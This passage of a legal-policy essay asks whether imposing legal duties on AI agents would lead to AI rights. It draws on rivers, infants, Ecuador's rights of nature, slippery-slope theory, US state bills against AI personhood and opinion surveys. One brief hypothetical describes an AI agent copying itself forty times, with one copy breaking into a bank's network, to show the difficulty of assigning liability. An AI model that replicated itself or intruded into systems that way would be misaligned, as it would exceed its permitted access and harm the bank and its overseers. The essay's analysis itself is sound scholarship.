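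Rajagopalan thinks the law could not deter such an agent directly, because "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". Arbel (2026) and co-authors disagree. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI systems run, and that holds the computing power and other resources the systems need for their goals. They expect it to respond rationally to the threat of liability, which would take away some of those resources. The AI systems don't have to feel anything for this to work, but they do need goals, and the company has to own property, so the entity being deterred has rights as well as duties.

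The A-corp is also meant to solve a problem that rivers don't have. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that opposes AI personhood, points out that a river is a single thing, whereas an AI system can be copied. Suppose an agent makes forty copies of itself and one copy breaks into a bank's network. If only that copy has the duty, the copy may have been deleted before anyone notices the break-in. If all forty-one agents have the duty, forty are answerable for something they didn't do. Under correlativity, the bank has a right against somebody, but it can't use that right until there is a legal rule for counting the agents.

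Rajagopalan's solution traces responsibility back to a human. She borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries, and would require registration, identification, verification, proof of financial responsibility, records covering the agent's whole life, and a way to suspend it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar plan, in which every obligation belongs to an existing legal person. An agent that lost contact with its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired, and the systems it tried to use would deny it access. Under either plan, the agent doesn't need duties of its own. O'Keefe's point about employers is still a reason to impose them, since it is easier to hold the owner liable for the agent's wrong if the law recognises that the agent did wrong.

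Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has sent Congress a draft bill for companies that AI agents own and run, with human shareholders allowed but not required, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody would be left to hold accountable, and that prison means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that legal personhood would make the agents easier to control, because the authorities could fine them, disable them, seize their assets or dissolve them. He may be right about some of these penalties, but the authorities can seize assets only from something that owns them, so his companies would have rights as well as duties.

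## How the cases bear on slippery-slope arguments about AI

Milei wants AI agents to have rights as well as duties. A lawmaker who wants only the duties might still vote against imposing them for fear that rights would follow. This is a slippery-slope argument, which holds that an acceptable first step makes an unwanted later step more likely. Some scholars think that rights for AI agents would make humans safer, but anyone who fears such rights needs to know how duties might lead to them.

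A slippery slope to legal rights for AI could take at least four routes. Duties might logically entail rights. Judges might treat a river's rights as a precedent for software. Duties might require legal machinery that makes rights easier to add. Or people might come to feel that agents with duties deserve rights too. The cases of infants, the Whanganui River and nature in Ecuador affect these routes differently, so they neither weaken nor strengthen the slippery-slope argument as a whole.

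### How one law can lead to another

Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), uses "slippery slope" for any situation in which a decision you like materially raises the probability that *other people* will make a decision you oppose. Slippery-slope arguments have a poor reputation, partly because people hear them as claims about logic. The usual reply is that if a sensible line separates two policies, we can adopt one and stop there. Volokh thinks this reply is inadequate because later voters, legislators and judges may not draw the line in the same place.

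This can happen because the first step makes the second cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on putting video cameras on street lamps. A fifth of the voters oppose all cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition, and three-fifths want cameras with it. In each group that wants cameras, 30% object to the expense. If the city proposed cameras with face recognition at first, only 42% would support it. Plain cameras get 56%, so the city installs them. A few years later, 60% support adding face recognition at no extra cost. The people who wanted only plain cameras have helped to bring about face recognition, even though nobody has changed their mind about it.

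Laws can also change attitudes. Most people know little about the drug peyote, so they can reasonably treat the ban on it as some evidence that it is dangerous. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers told people that Congress had already enacted them. He expects such effects mainly on complicated questions about which people have no firm views.

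Precedent is the mechanism lawyers know best. A judge who allows one thing has to give a reason, and that reason may cover other things. Even if it doesn't, later judges may find the line arbitrary. By the early 1940s, the US Supreme Court protected political advocacy unless it created a "clear and present danger" of serious harm. In 1948 the court extended the protection to entertainment, largely because the judges found it too hard to separate entertaining from informing. It later protected much sexual material as well, which some of the earlier judges may not have wanted.

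Volokh admits that it is usually very hard to prove that one law caused another, because the second might have passed anyway. A first step can also make the next one less likely, for example by alarming its opponents. So the slippery-slope argument depends on how much the first step changes the probability of the next. Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents have a 30% chance of getting rights if the law gives them duties, and a 28% chance if it doesn't. Someone who fears AI rights should then weigh only the extra two percentage points against the benefits of the duties.

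### Do duties entail rights?

If having duties logically entailed having rights, a legislature that imposed duties on AI agents could not consistently deny them rights. The correlativity of rights and duties does not establish this entailment, because the right that matches a duty belongs to whoever the duty protects. The entailment therefore has to rest on a different claim, that rights and duties must come together in the same holder.

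A newborn without property is a counterexample to the claim that rights-holders must have duties, and Ecuador's Nature arguably is too, though a defender of the claim could cite the Whanganui River. But the argument that legal duties on AI would entail rights for AI depends on the converse claim, that whoever has duties must have rights. Cases of rights without duties can't directly refute that.

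Someone might believe that giving AI legal duties would lead to giving it rights, and that giving it rights would lead to duties, because they think the law grants the two only together. Infants and Ecuador's ecosystems remove that reason for either belief, since the law gives them rights without duties.

The New York judges in Tommy's case reasoned differently, saying that society gives rights in return for accepting duties. Babies show that nobody *has* to earn rights this way, but earning them might still be enough, just as a man who gives his niece £50 for her birthday still owes his gardener her wages. If an AI agent performs its duties for years, perhaps society owes it something too. The best answer is that if nothing can be good or bad for the agent, it is hard to see how anyone could be treating it unfairly. This answer has little to do with babies or rivers.

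Entailment is therefore the weakest of the four routes. The examples of infants and Ecuador weaken it further, but only to the extent that they undermine the idea that rights and duties come as a package. The slippery slopes Volokh describes don't depend on entailment, so refuting it doesn't rule them out.

### If a river can have rights, why not software?

Gellers (2021), in *Rights for Robots*, gives the most developed argument from environmental law to rights for machines. He compared four court rulings on the rights of nature, two from Latin America and two from India. In his view, the Latin American rulings support rights only for natural things, but the Indian ones could also cover intelligent machines. The judges in Uttarakhand had held that the needs of society determine what counts as a legal person, a test that does not require the person to be natural or even alive.

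The Uttarakhand cases also show how fast a precedent can spread. After the High Court declared the Ganga and the Yamuna to be legal persons, a lawyer, Lalit Miglani, asked the same two judges to do the same for the Himalayas, glaciers and other bodies of water. They agreed, citing New Zealand's Te Urewera Act among other sources, and their list also included air, meadows and springs. By the following year, the court had extended legal personhood to the entire animal kingdom. This resembles the slope Volokh describes for judges who want to treat like cases alike, because once the judges had protected a river, they had no obvious reason to refuse the glacier that feeds it.

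Software resembles a river much less than a glacier does. Gellers himself describes the reasoning in these rulings as reactive and specific to its context, and he leaves open whether judges would apply it to technology. The Indian judges thought society needed the rivers to be legal persons because pollution was destroying them. A judge would have to find a comparable need before making an AI agent a legal person.

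Rivers may not add much to older precedents, either. Gellers points out that American law has long treated companies and ships as persons because it is useful to do so. What the Whanganui adds is an entity with property and liabilities that isn't made up of people, so one can't explain its status by saying that it is really just a group of humans. (Indian law already had the Hindu idol, which humans also make.)

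One reply to Gellers is that river laws rest on Indigenous claims. New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person to settle a dispute with Māori tribes who had regarded it as a living whole for centuries. No one has a treaty claim on behalf of software, so a judge who accepts Parliament's reason for the river can reject rights for software without being arbitrary.

This reply suits New Zealand better than other places. According to *Nature and the Law*, scholars disagree about whether rights of nature express Indigenous thought or distort it to fit Western institutions. Most rights-of-nature measures come from courts and local governments, and far fewer come from Indigenous law. Gellers also cites writers who draw on Indigenous ideas to include AI systems in a "circle of relationships" with nonhuman kin, so a law based on Indigenous ideas would not necessarily exclude machines.

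Another reply is that humans exercise the rights of rivers. Two accountable people can sue on behalf of the Whanganui River, which can't speak. A legislature could follow that precedent by appointing a guardian for an AI system, but the precedent doesn't support letting an AI agent decide for itself whom to sue and what to buy, which is presumably what worries people most about AI rights.

The other two cases give this route less support. A baby's rights are a poor precedent for software's, because she is human and can be hurt. Ecuador shows that a country can give rights to something without asking whether it is sentient, but its constitution gives such rights only to Nature. The Constitutional Court could extend them to Estrellita, a monkey, because she was part of Nature. It would be much harder to argue that software is.

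River laws might also influence people who never read them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a later serialisation of Volokh's article, explains that a law's effect on attitudes depends on what people think justifies it. People who see only the headline that a river is now a person may conclude that anything can be one, while those who think New Zealand was putting right an old injustice will learn nothing from this about software.

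These precedents seem to have had little influence outside environmental law so far. Courts in New York and Colorado refused habeas corpus to elephants in 2022 and 2025, well after Ecuador had recognised Nature's rights and New Zealand the legal personhood of the Whanganui River. Those foreign laws didn't bind American judges, but if they had a strong influence, one would expect elephants to benefit before software does.

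The river cases modestly strengthen the precedent route to AI rights, but they give little reason to oppose legal duties on AI, because the precedents exist whether or not a legislature imposes those duties. If, for example, the precedents raise the chance of AI rights from 28% to 31% without duties, they probably raise it by about as much with duties. The slippery-slope argument depends on how much imposing duties raises the chance of AI rights, and the river cases hardly change that.

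### Machinery that makes rights easier to add

O'Keefe accepts that once the law recognises AI agents and imposes duties on them, it is "easier" to grant them rights later, but he adds that this creates "no obligation to do so". He considers this an advantage because it is unclear whether AI agents should have rights, and his proposal keeps the option open. Someone who is sure that they shouldn't will agree that duties make rights easier to grant, but will see that as a disadvantage.

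Volokh's street cameras help explain why the next step would be easier. To impose duties on AI agents, a legislature has to define an agent, courts have to decide how to count its copies, and somebody probably has to keep a register. This work is expensive and contentious, but a later bill to let agents own property could reuse the definitions and the register. Lawmakers who had opposed property rights for agents only because of the trouble involved might then support them.

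Giving an AI legal duties also reduces the legal work needed to grant it rights later. *Nature and the Law* reports that Western legal theory treats legal personhood as a precondition for having certain rights, and an agent that already owes duties in its own name has much of that status.

The Whanganui statute can't test O'Keefe's claim, because section 14 gave the river both rights and duties in a single sentence. The river never had duties without rights, so the statute can't show whether duties lead to rights. A test would need entities that received only duties, and a record of what happened to them afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues know of none since the abolition of slavery. Enslaved people did later gain rights, but because they were human beings whom the law had wronged, not because they had duties.

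Infants and Ecuador don't test whether duties lead to rights either. A child has rights from birth and acquires most of her duties later. Ecuador gave Nature rights in 2008 and has never added duties. *Nature and the Law* counts 260 approved measures by 2022 that gave nature legal rights, but only 47 framed in terms of legal personhood. Ecuador does show that a country can grant rights without imposing duties first, so a legislature determined to give AI agents rights could do the same.

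The Whanganui statute shows the risk of copying its wording into other laws. If the drafters of an AI statute copied section 14 to impose duties, they would also confer rights, though careful drafting could avoid this.

Money is a harder problem. The Whanganui River received property along with its liabilities, whereas Ecuador's Nature received neither. Suppose an AI agent with duties but no property defrauds 300 pensioners, and its developer has vanished. The pensioners would understandably ask the legislature to require every agent to hold some money. If the money belonged to the agent, someone would soon have to decide whether the agent could spend it and whether it could sue anyone who stole it.

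Volokh describes a similar mechanism, in which people who see others flouting a rule support stronger measures to enforce it instead of giving it up. In this example, the stronger measure would be a right to own property, though the legislature could instead require insurance or have a human trustee hold the money.

Duties on AI agents could also affect what courts do later. In *Baker v. State* (1999), the Vermont Supreme Court held that same-sex couples must get all or most of the legal benefits of marriage. The state had argued that it could reserve these benefits for opposite-sex couples because children do better with both a male and a female role model. The judges answered that the legislature had removed the barriers to adoption by same-sex couples in 1996. That earlier statute undermined the state's reason for refusing same-sex couples the benefits of marriage.

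A legislature that imposed duties on AI agents because they can reason about the law and form intentions would find it harder to argue later that they are mere tools. It could still argue that they have no interests to protect. A legislature that wants to impose duties without granting rights should therefore give that reason from the start, although Volokh warns that later judges may pay little attention to such statements.

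Duties might even make rights less likely. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have rights partly so that they have something to lose from a conflict with humans. If duties made AI systems reliably law-abiding, this argument would be weaker. A legislature can also try to block AI rights in advance, as some American states have done by barring AI personhood. Volokh thinks such barriers can make a first step easier to accept, because people who fear the second step can worry less about it. But he was discussing constitutional rights, which are much harder to repeal than a statute.

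The most plausible route from duties to rights is through property. The Whanganui statute is weak evidence that an entity with liabilities tends to get property as well, though it is no evidence about whether rights follow duties.

### Whether people could go on withholding rights

In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues raise a doubt they credit to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Even if the law can coherently give AI agents duties and no rights, it may be impossible "as a matter of sociology" to withhold rights forever. Once agents are economically, socially and legally significant, people may be strongly tempted to grant them rights, whether or not there is a good moral case for it. O'Keefe and colleagues pose this as a question prompted by the history of slavery and offer no further evidence.

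American conscription provides some evidence that imposing a duty can lead to the granting of a right. In 1942, the United States lowered the minimum draft age to eighteen, but the voting age was still twenty-one. In most states, an eighteen-year-old soldier was still an infant, the old legal term for a minor. "Old enough to fight, old enough to vote" became a popular slogan, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age to eighteen. The duty to serve did not logically require a right to vote, and the change took almost thirty years. But many people thought it unfair to impose such a heavy duty on someone who had no vote, and this was a large part of the case for the change.

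The comparison with AI is limited. The slogan worked because soldiers could be killed and had parents who voted. An AI agent required to refuse illegal orders isn't obviously giving anything up.

The three main cases show that people can secure rights for others who can't ask for them, but the pressure for those rights didn't come from any duties the holders had. Adults protect babies because they care about them. The Whanganui iwi pressed their claim because of their own relationship with the river, not because the river was carrying out obligations. Ecuador's voters approved a constitution that gave Nature rights and imposed no duties on it.

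If AI follows this pattern, most of the pressure would arise even without legal duties. Of the three kinds of significance in the footnote, only the legal kind depends on those duties. An AI agent that manages a firm's accounts would matter economically, and one that keeps a widower company would matter socially, whether or not it had legal duties.

Duties could still add to the pressure for AI rights by changing attitudes. If newspapers regularly reported that a court had found an AI agent guilty of fraud, readers might get used to thinking of agents as capable of guilt, and then start to wonder whether a court had treated one unfairly. Two of Volokh's conditions for this kind of slope are that the subject is complicated, with few people having a worked-out theory of it, and that people don't already feel strongly about it. Legal personhood meets the first condition, but many people do feel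 strongly about AI. A long run of fraud convictions might also just make agents unpopular.

Rozenshtein's doubt is reasonable, but it isn't strong evidence that duties on AI would lead to rights. The three cases make it more believable that social pressure could produce rights for AI. They don't suggest that imposing duties would create much of that pressure.

### Welfare protections for AI without duties

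Infants have rights without owing duties, and so do ecosystems in Ecuador. Opponents of AI rights therefore can't keep AI from getting rights by refusing to impose duties on it. If scientists found good evidence that some AI systems can suffer, advocates for those systems wouldn't have to show that they had duties, or even that they could have any, because nobody requires that of a newborn baby.

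O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule out such protection, and treat it as a separate question from whether agents should have duties. They also observe that the law protects animals by imposing duties on humans. An owner who starves his dog can be guilty of a crime, although the dog has no duties to him.

A welfare law for AI could take the same form. It might forbid companies from keeping a system running in a state that is probably painful, and let an inspector check compliance. The law would impose duties on the companies but none on the system. As with rivers, the system would have a claim-right only if the companies owed the duty to it rather than to the public.

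One country might impose duties on AI agents while its neighbour refuses, in order to keep AI systems out of the law altogether. If evidence then appears that AI systems suffer, campaigners in both countries can make the same case for protecting them. The neighbour's government could reply that AI systems have no duties, but it would have to explain why babies, who have none either, still have rights. The reply would also be circular, since AI systems would have no duties only because the government had refused to impose any. The neighbour would also have gone without whatever safety the duties provided.

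Whether it makes sense to oppose legal duties on AI as a precaution depends on which AI rights one fears. Opposing duties would do almost nothing to prevent a right not to suffer. It would do more to prevent rights to own property, make contracts and sue, since the legal arrangements for imposing duties make those rights easier to add. It might help prevent a right to hold a bank account, for example, though insurance and careful drafting could achieve much of the same result while keeping the duties.

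## What legislatures and surveys show about rivers and AI

Several American states have tried to rule out AI rights by passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems. Three of these laws also deny personhood to natural features in the same sentence, so some lawmakers evidently see rivers and AI as part of the same problem. The wording of such laws affects whether a state could still impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

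### Three laws that list nature and AI together

Idaho acted first, in 2022. Its statute, reproduced in the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". A second sentence preserves the legal personhood of companies, towns and other entities that Idaho already recognised.

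The law professor Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reviews recordings of the hearings in Idaho and Utah. The first Idaho draft said "animals" without "nonhuman", which would have included humans, and the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, replaced it within a week. She told her colleagues that groups were using personhood to keep people from using natural resources. The agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that farm animals would gain rights. She admitted that nobody was campaigning for personhood for nonhumans in Idaho and called her bill "proactive".

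Her main AI example was a planned robot brothel in Texas, whose robots she said were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this; Houston had simply banned the business.

The Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, gave a better reason for putting these things on one list. It argued that property rights include the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology. On this view, forests and AI systems belong on the same list because people own both, and an owner could lose control of either if it became a legal person. This argument doesn't depend on rights for forests leading to rights for AI.

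North Dakota Representative Cole Christensen testified that he read a World Economic Forum article called "What if nature became a legal person?" and then found a discussion of AI inventors (North Dakota House Human Services Committee, *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes*, 2023). That discussion suggested that the usual definition of a legal person, a subject of rights and obligations, was probably broad enough to include AI. So he worried more about a loose definition that could include both nature and AI than about judges treating a river as a precedent for software.

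A lobbyist at the same hearing mentioned a Californian tribe that had made the Klamath River a person, and went on to AI and a man who had married his computer. (He added that a federal judge had overturned the river's status in 2020. He may have been thinking of Toledo, Ohio, where a federal court declared a local ordinance on the rights of Lake Erie void that year.)

Christensen's original bill would have denied personhood, and any right that comes with it, to all these entities, including corporations and governments. The version that passed, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, only adds a sentence excluding "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" from the state's general definition of "person".

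Utah's 2024 law, H.B. 249, has the longest list. It bars the legislature, courts, local governments and state agencies with rule-making power from granting or recognising legal personhood in any of eleven kinds of thing. AI comes first, and the others include bodies of water, plants, weather and "an astronomical object".

Liebman reports that the sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, got the idea from a constituent and at first laughed at it, but changed his mind after reading online that environmentalists were using personhood as a "weapon". His examples were a river in Brazil, the elephant Happy and dairy cows. The bill also had a target in Utah, the activists' campaign for the Great Salt Lake's right to exist. According to Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*, that campaign was under way when the state's House passed the bill by 58 votes to 11.

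Nature was the main concern in all three states, and AI was an addition. Rights for rivers elsewhere seem to have provoked laws against AI personhood there, the opposite of a slippery slope. Volokh allowed for this when he wrote that a first step can alarm its opponents. But Idaho and Utah were unlikely to give AI systems rights in the near future anyway, so the effect on the rights AI systems get may be close to zero.

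### Bills about AI alone

Most of the newer bills leave nature out. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts twelve states with bills since 2022 that declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them personhood or do something related. It lists religious belief, human accountability for harm and child safety as the main motives, and does not include rivers among them.

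Ohio's H.B. 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from being persons, marrying, running companies or owning property (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The analysis doesn't mention natural features, but Debele, in *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, lists Ohio among the states that had already stopped local governments from granting rights to nature. The Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Committee Activity* (2025) records three hearings, the last in November 2025. The bill was still pending in June 2026.

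Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard proposed a similar ban because he thinks AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). He also mentioned people trying to marry their AI companions. The state House passed his bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it apparently went no further. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of Oklahoma's few AI rules and quoted Maynard as hoping to bring back some of his ideas.

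Tennessee's S.B. 837 got further, passing the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). It is less clear whether the bill became law. Another AI Law Wiki page reports that the governor signed it in April, and the forum post counts Tennessee among the states that have passed such a law, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in late June.

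A Missouri House committee voted an AI bill out in April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Senate bill stalled after the White House intervened, its sponsor complained in The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*. Two fellow Republicans were worried about losing federal money under President Trump's order against state AI rules. A Missouri House bill defines "person" in almost the same words as Ohio's, and both define "emergent properties" of AI systems. They probably share a template, so these bills may be spreading more because states copy each other than because each has noticed the same danger.

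The votes are more informative about rivers than the speeches are. By Liebman's count, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the Idaho and Utah bills, which covered nature, animals and AI together, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. The AI-only bills had much broader support in the lower houses of Oklahoma and Tennessee. They received far more votes than either chamber has Republicans, so a good number of Democrats must have voted in favour.

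If accepting rights for lakes and animals led people to accept rights for AI, we would expect the same politicians to oppose both bills that deny rights to nature and animals and bills that deny them to AI. Instead, many Democrats seem to oppose only the first kind. The comparison is rough, because these are different legislators in different states, and a Democrat in Idaho could have voted no simply because the bill seemed unnecessary. Tennessee's Senate vote also looks more like a party split. Still, the votes are some evidence that politicians easily distinguish between rights for a lake and rights for a chatbot.

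### Whether a state could still impose duties

Would the laws against AI personhood prevent a state from requiring AI agents that trade shares to refuse any order to manipulate the market? The agent would have the duty itself, as in O'Keefe's proposal, but would get no rights.

Idaho's answer depends on what counts as a legal person, which its statute doesn't define. If a legal person is anything with either rights or duties, the trading law would make the agent a person, which Idaho forbids. There is no conflict if a person must have both, as O'Keefe and his co-authors assume. The statute is in a chapter of the Idaho Code on the parties to civil lawsuits, so a judge might conclude that lawmakers were thinking mainly of who can sue and be sued.

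North Dakota's law excludes AI from the definition of "person," so an existing ban that begins "no person shall" would not apply to an AI agent. The legislature could still write a new duty that names AI agents.

Utah defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" or of another kind of person, such as a company. The natural reading is that the law forbids granting rights and obligations together, so duties alone would be allowed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which sued to overturn the law in January 2025, reads it more broadly, as stripping courts of the power to recognise "legal rights or duties". With "or" in place of "and", the trading law looks forbidden. A Utah court dismissed the lawsuit in May 2025 without reaching the constitutional arguments, so it didn't settle which reading is correct.

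Liebman asks, but does not answer, whether a city could tax an AI system if it gave the system no rights. Elsewhere he writes that duties for AI would probably require some matching rights, such as the right to own property with which to pay a judgment. A judge who agreed with him might hold that even a law imposing only duties in effect grants personhood.

Legislatures could still override these laws, because they are ordinary statutes. The Regulatory Review objects that they close the question of AI personhood "permanently", but Utah's legislature can't bind its successors with an ordinary statute, and a later law imposing duties on trading agents would normally prevail over the older ban. In practice, the Utah law restrains courts and city councils.

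Ohio's bill is the only one here that plainly targets duties. Under the bill, an AI system cannot bear liability, and any attempt to make it liable is void. The system's user or owner, and sometimes its developer, would be responsible for harm it causes. A legislature might still tell the trading agent what to do, but nobody could hold the agent answerable for disobeying, so in practice the duty would fall on the humans.

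Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) explains that the sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, wants to stop people and companies from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it. He worries that humans could use an agent with legal duties to avoid responsibility, not that the agent would go on to acquire rights. A witness in North Dakota raised a similar point in 2023, warning that there might be no person and no bank account to sue. O'Keefe's proposal would keep developers and users responsible alongside the agent, so it is compatible with Claggett's aim but not with his bill.

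| Law or bill | Does it cover natural features? | Status | Would it forbid duties without rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Yes | In force | Unclear, because it doesn't define personhood |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Yes | In force | No |
| Utah, 2024 | Yes | In force | Probably not, although its challengers read it more broadly |
| Ohio H.B. 469 | No | Pending in June 2026 | Yes, where the duty carries liability |
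| Tennessee S.B. 837 | Apparently not | Passed both chambers, but reports conflict on whether it is law | Apparently not |

The entry for Tennessee is based on AI Law Wiki's summary, according to which the bill excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". A company is none of these either, but it still has legal duties, such as paying taxes.

AI-run companies are another gap. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban on AI personhood conflicts with its protection of companies, because software can increasingly run a company. An AI system that can't be a legal person in Idaho might therefore act through a company, which is a legal person.

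### How far rights of nature have spread

If rights for nature made rights for AI much more likely, the effect should appear first in the places that have adopted rights for nature. Quite a few places have done so, though the number depends on what one counts.

Liebman, using figures from a 2023 article, reports that six countries, about seven tribal nations and fifty municipalities in the United States have recognised rights of nature. A few did so before Ecuador's 2008 constitution. The Navajo Nation recognised the rights of all creation in 2002, and the Pennsylvania borough of Tamaqua declared ecosystems to be "persons" in 2006.

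*Nature and the Law* gives a much higher total, 260 approved measures by 2022, because it counts measures rather than places. A country with one constitutional chapter and ten court rulings could add eleven to that total but only one to Liebman's. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, an online database, also includes proposals that have failed or are still under discussion. Its total helps show how active the movement is, but it would exaggerate how much law there is.

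The places that gave rights to rivers do not appear to have given AI systems rights or duties. Liebman knows of no court or jurisdiction that has recognised an AI system as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at a technology conference that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. The government never published any documents to support this, and it was probably a publicity stunt. Saudi Arabia is also not one of the countries known for giving rights to rivers.

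An Argentine court held that Sandra, an orangutan in the Buenos Aires zoo, was a nonhuman person, but an appeal court vacated that part of the decision. President Milei's draft bill for AI-run companies came later, but his argument for it doesn't depend on what the judges said about Sandra.

Many governments have granted rights to nature and none, so far as anyone has reported, to AI. The absence of AI grants is less reassuring than it sounds because the relevant sample is small. Tamaqua could do little for AI systems, so the useful sample is closer to the six countries than to the fifty towns. AI agents that can do serious work have also existed for only about three years, which gives eighteen country-years in which a grant could have happened. If each country had a 5% chance of granting AI rights each year, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing no grants in that period. Even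 with a 15% yearly chance, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

Although these figures are only illustrative, they show that the record can rule out a steep slope but not a gentle one. It also can't show whether *duties* on AI lead to rights, since no country has imposed any.

### What the public thinks

Surveys can show changes in opinion long before those changes appear in law. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 American adults how much the law should protect nine groups. The groups included people inside and outside the country, future generations, corporations, unions, animals, the environment and sentient AI, which they defined as AI that can feel pleasure or pain.

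About a third of the participants thought that sentient AI should be a legal person, or be able to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases. That was the lowest share for any of the nine groups, including the environment. When participants rated how much protection each group should have, they rated only corporations lower than sentient AI.

Respondents were asked to assume that the AI could suffer, which should have made them more willing to grant it legal status. Most still would not, though many would grant that status to the environment, which can't suffer as a whole. Few people seem to reason from sentience to legal rights as directly as some philosophers do.

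Newer results show somewhat more support. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues surveyed 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023 for the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. But 69% wanted to ban sentient AI, so a person can support rights for such a system and still not want it built. The two studies asked different questions, so the increase from a third to 38% does not show a trend. Both were also done before AI agents became common at work, and opinions may have changed since.

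Public support also depends on the kind of right. Liebman cites a study by Maartje de Graaf and colleagues, which found that people were more willing to grant robots basic rights, such as access to energy and updates, than the right to vote or own property. If that still holds, the public is most reluctant to grant the rights that would be easier to add once AI agents had legal duties.

The most telling poll on rights for nature comes from Utah. A student told the committee considering H.B. 249 that 60% of Utahns somewhat or strongly supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. Legislators passed the bill anyway, so the number of laws is not a reliable measure of public opinion. If 60% of some population supported rights for a lake and 38% supported rights for sentient AI, then at least 22% would have to support the first and not the second. The real figures come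 from different groups answering different questions, but nothing in them suggests that most people support or oppose the two together.

Some people do support rights for both rivers and AI. Martínez and Winter found that liberals were more willing than conservatives to protect sentient AI, and studies that Liebman cites find the same pattern for animals and the environment. We would see this pattern if accepting a river's rights made people more open to AI's, but also if a generous attitude towards outsiders led the same people to both views. We can't tell which explanation is right from a survey that asks everyone only once.

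An experiment could test whether learning about legal personhood for rivers or legal duties on AI changes people's views on AI rights, but no one seems to have published one. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that New Zealand had made the Whanganui River a legal person, that a state had imposed legal duties on AI agents, or that parking rules had changed. All three groups would then answer the same questions about whether AI systems should have the right to own property, to sue or to be free from suffering. Comparing each of the first two groups with the parking group would show the effect of reading about the river or the duties. The researchers would need about 4,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points.
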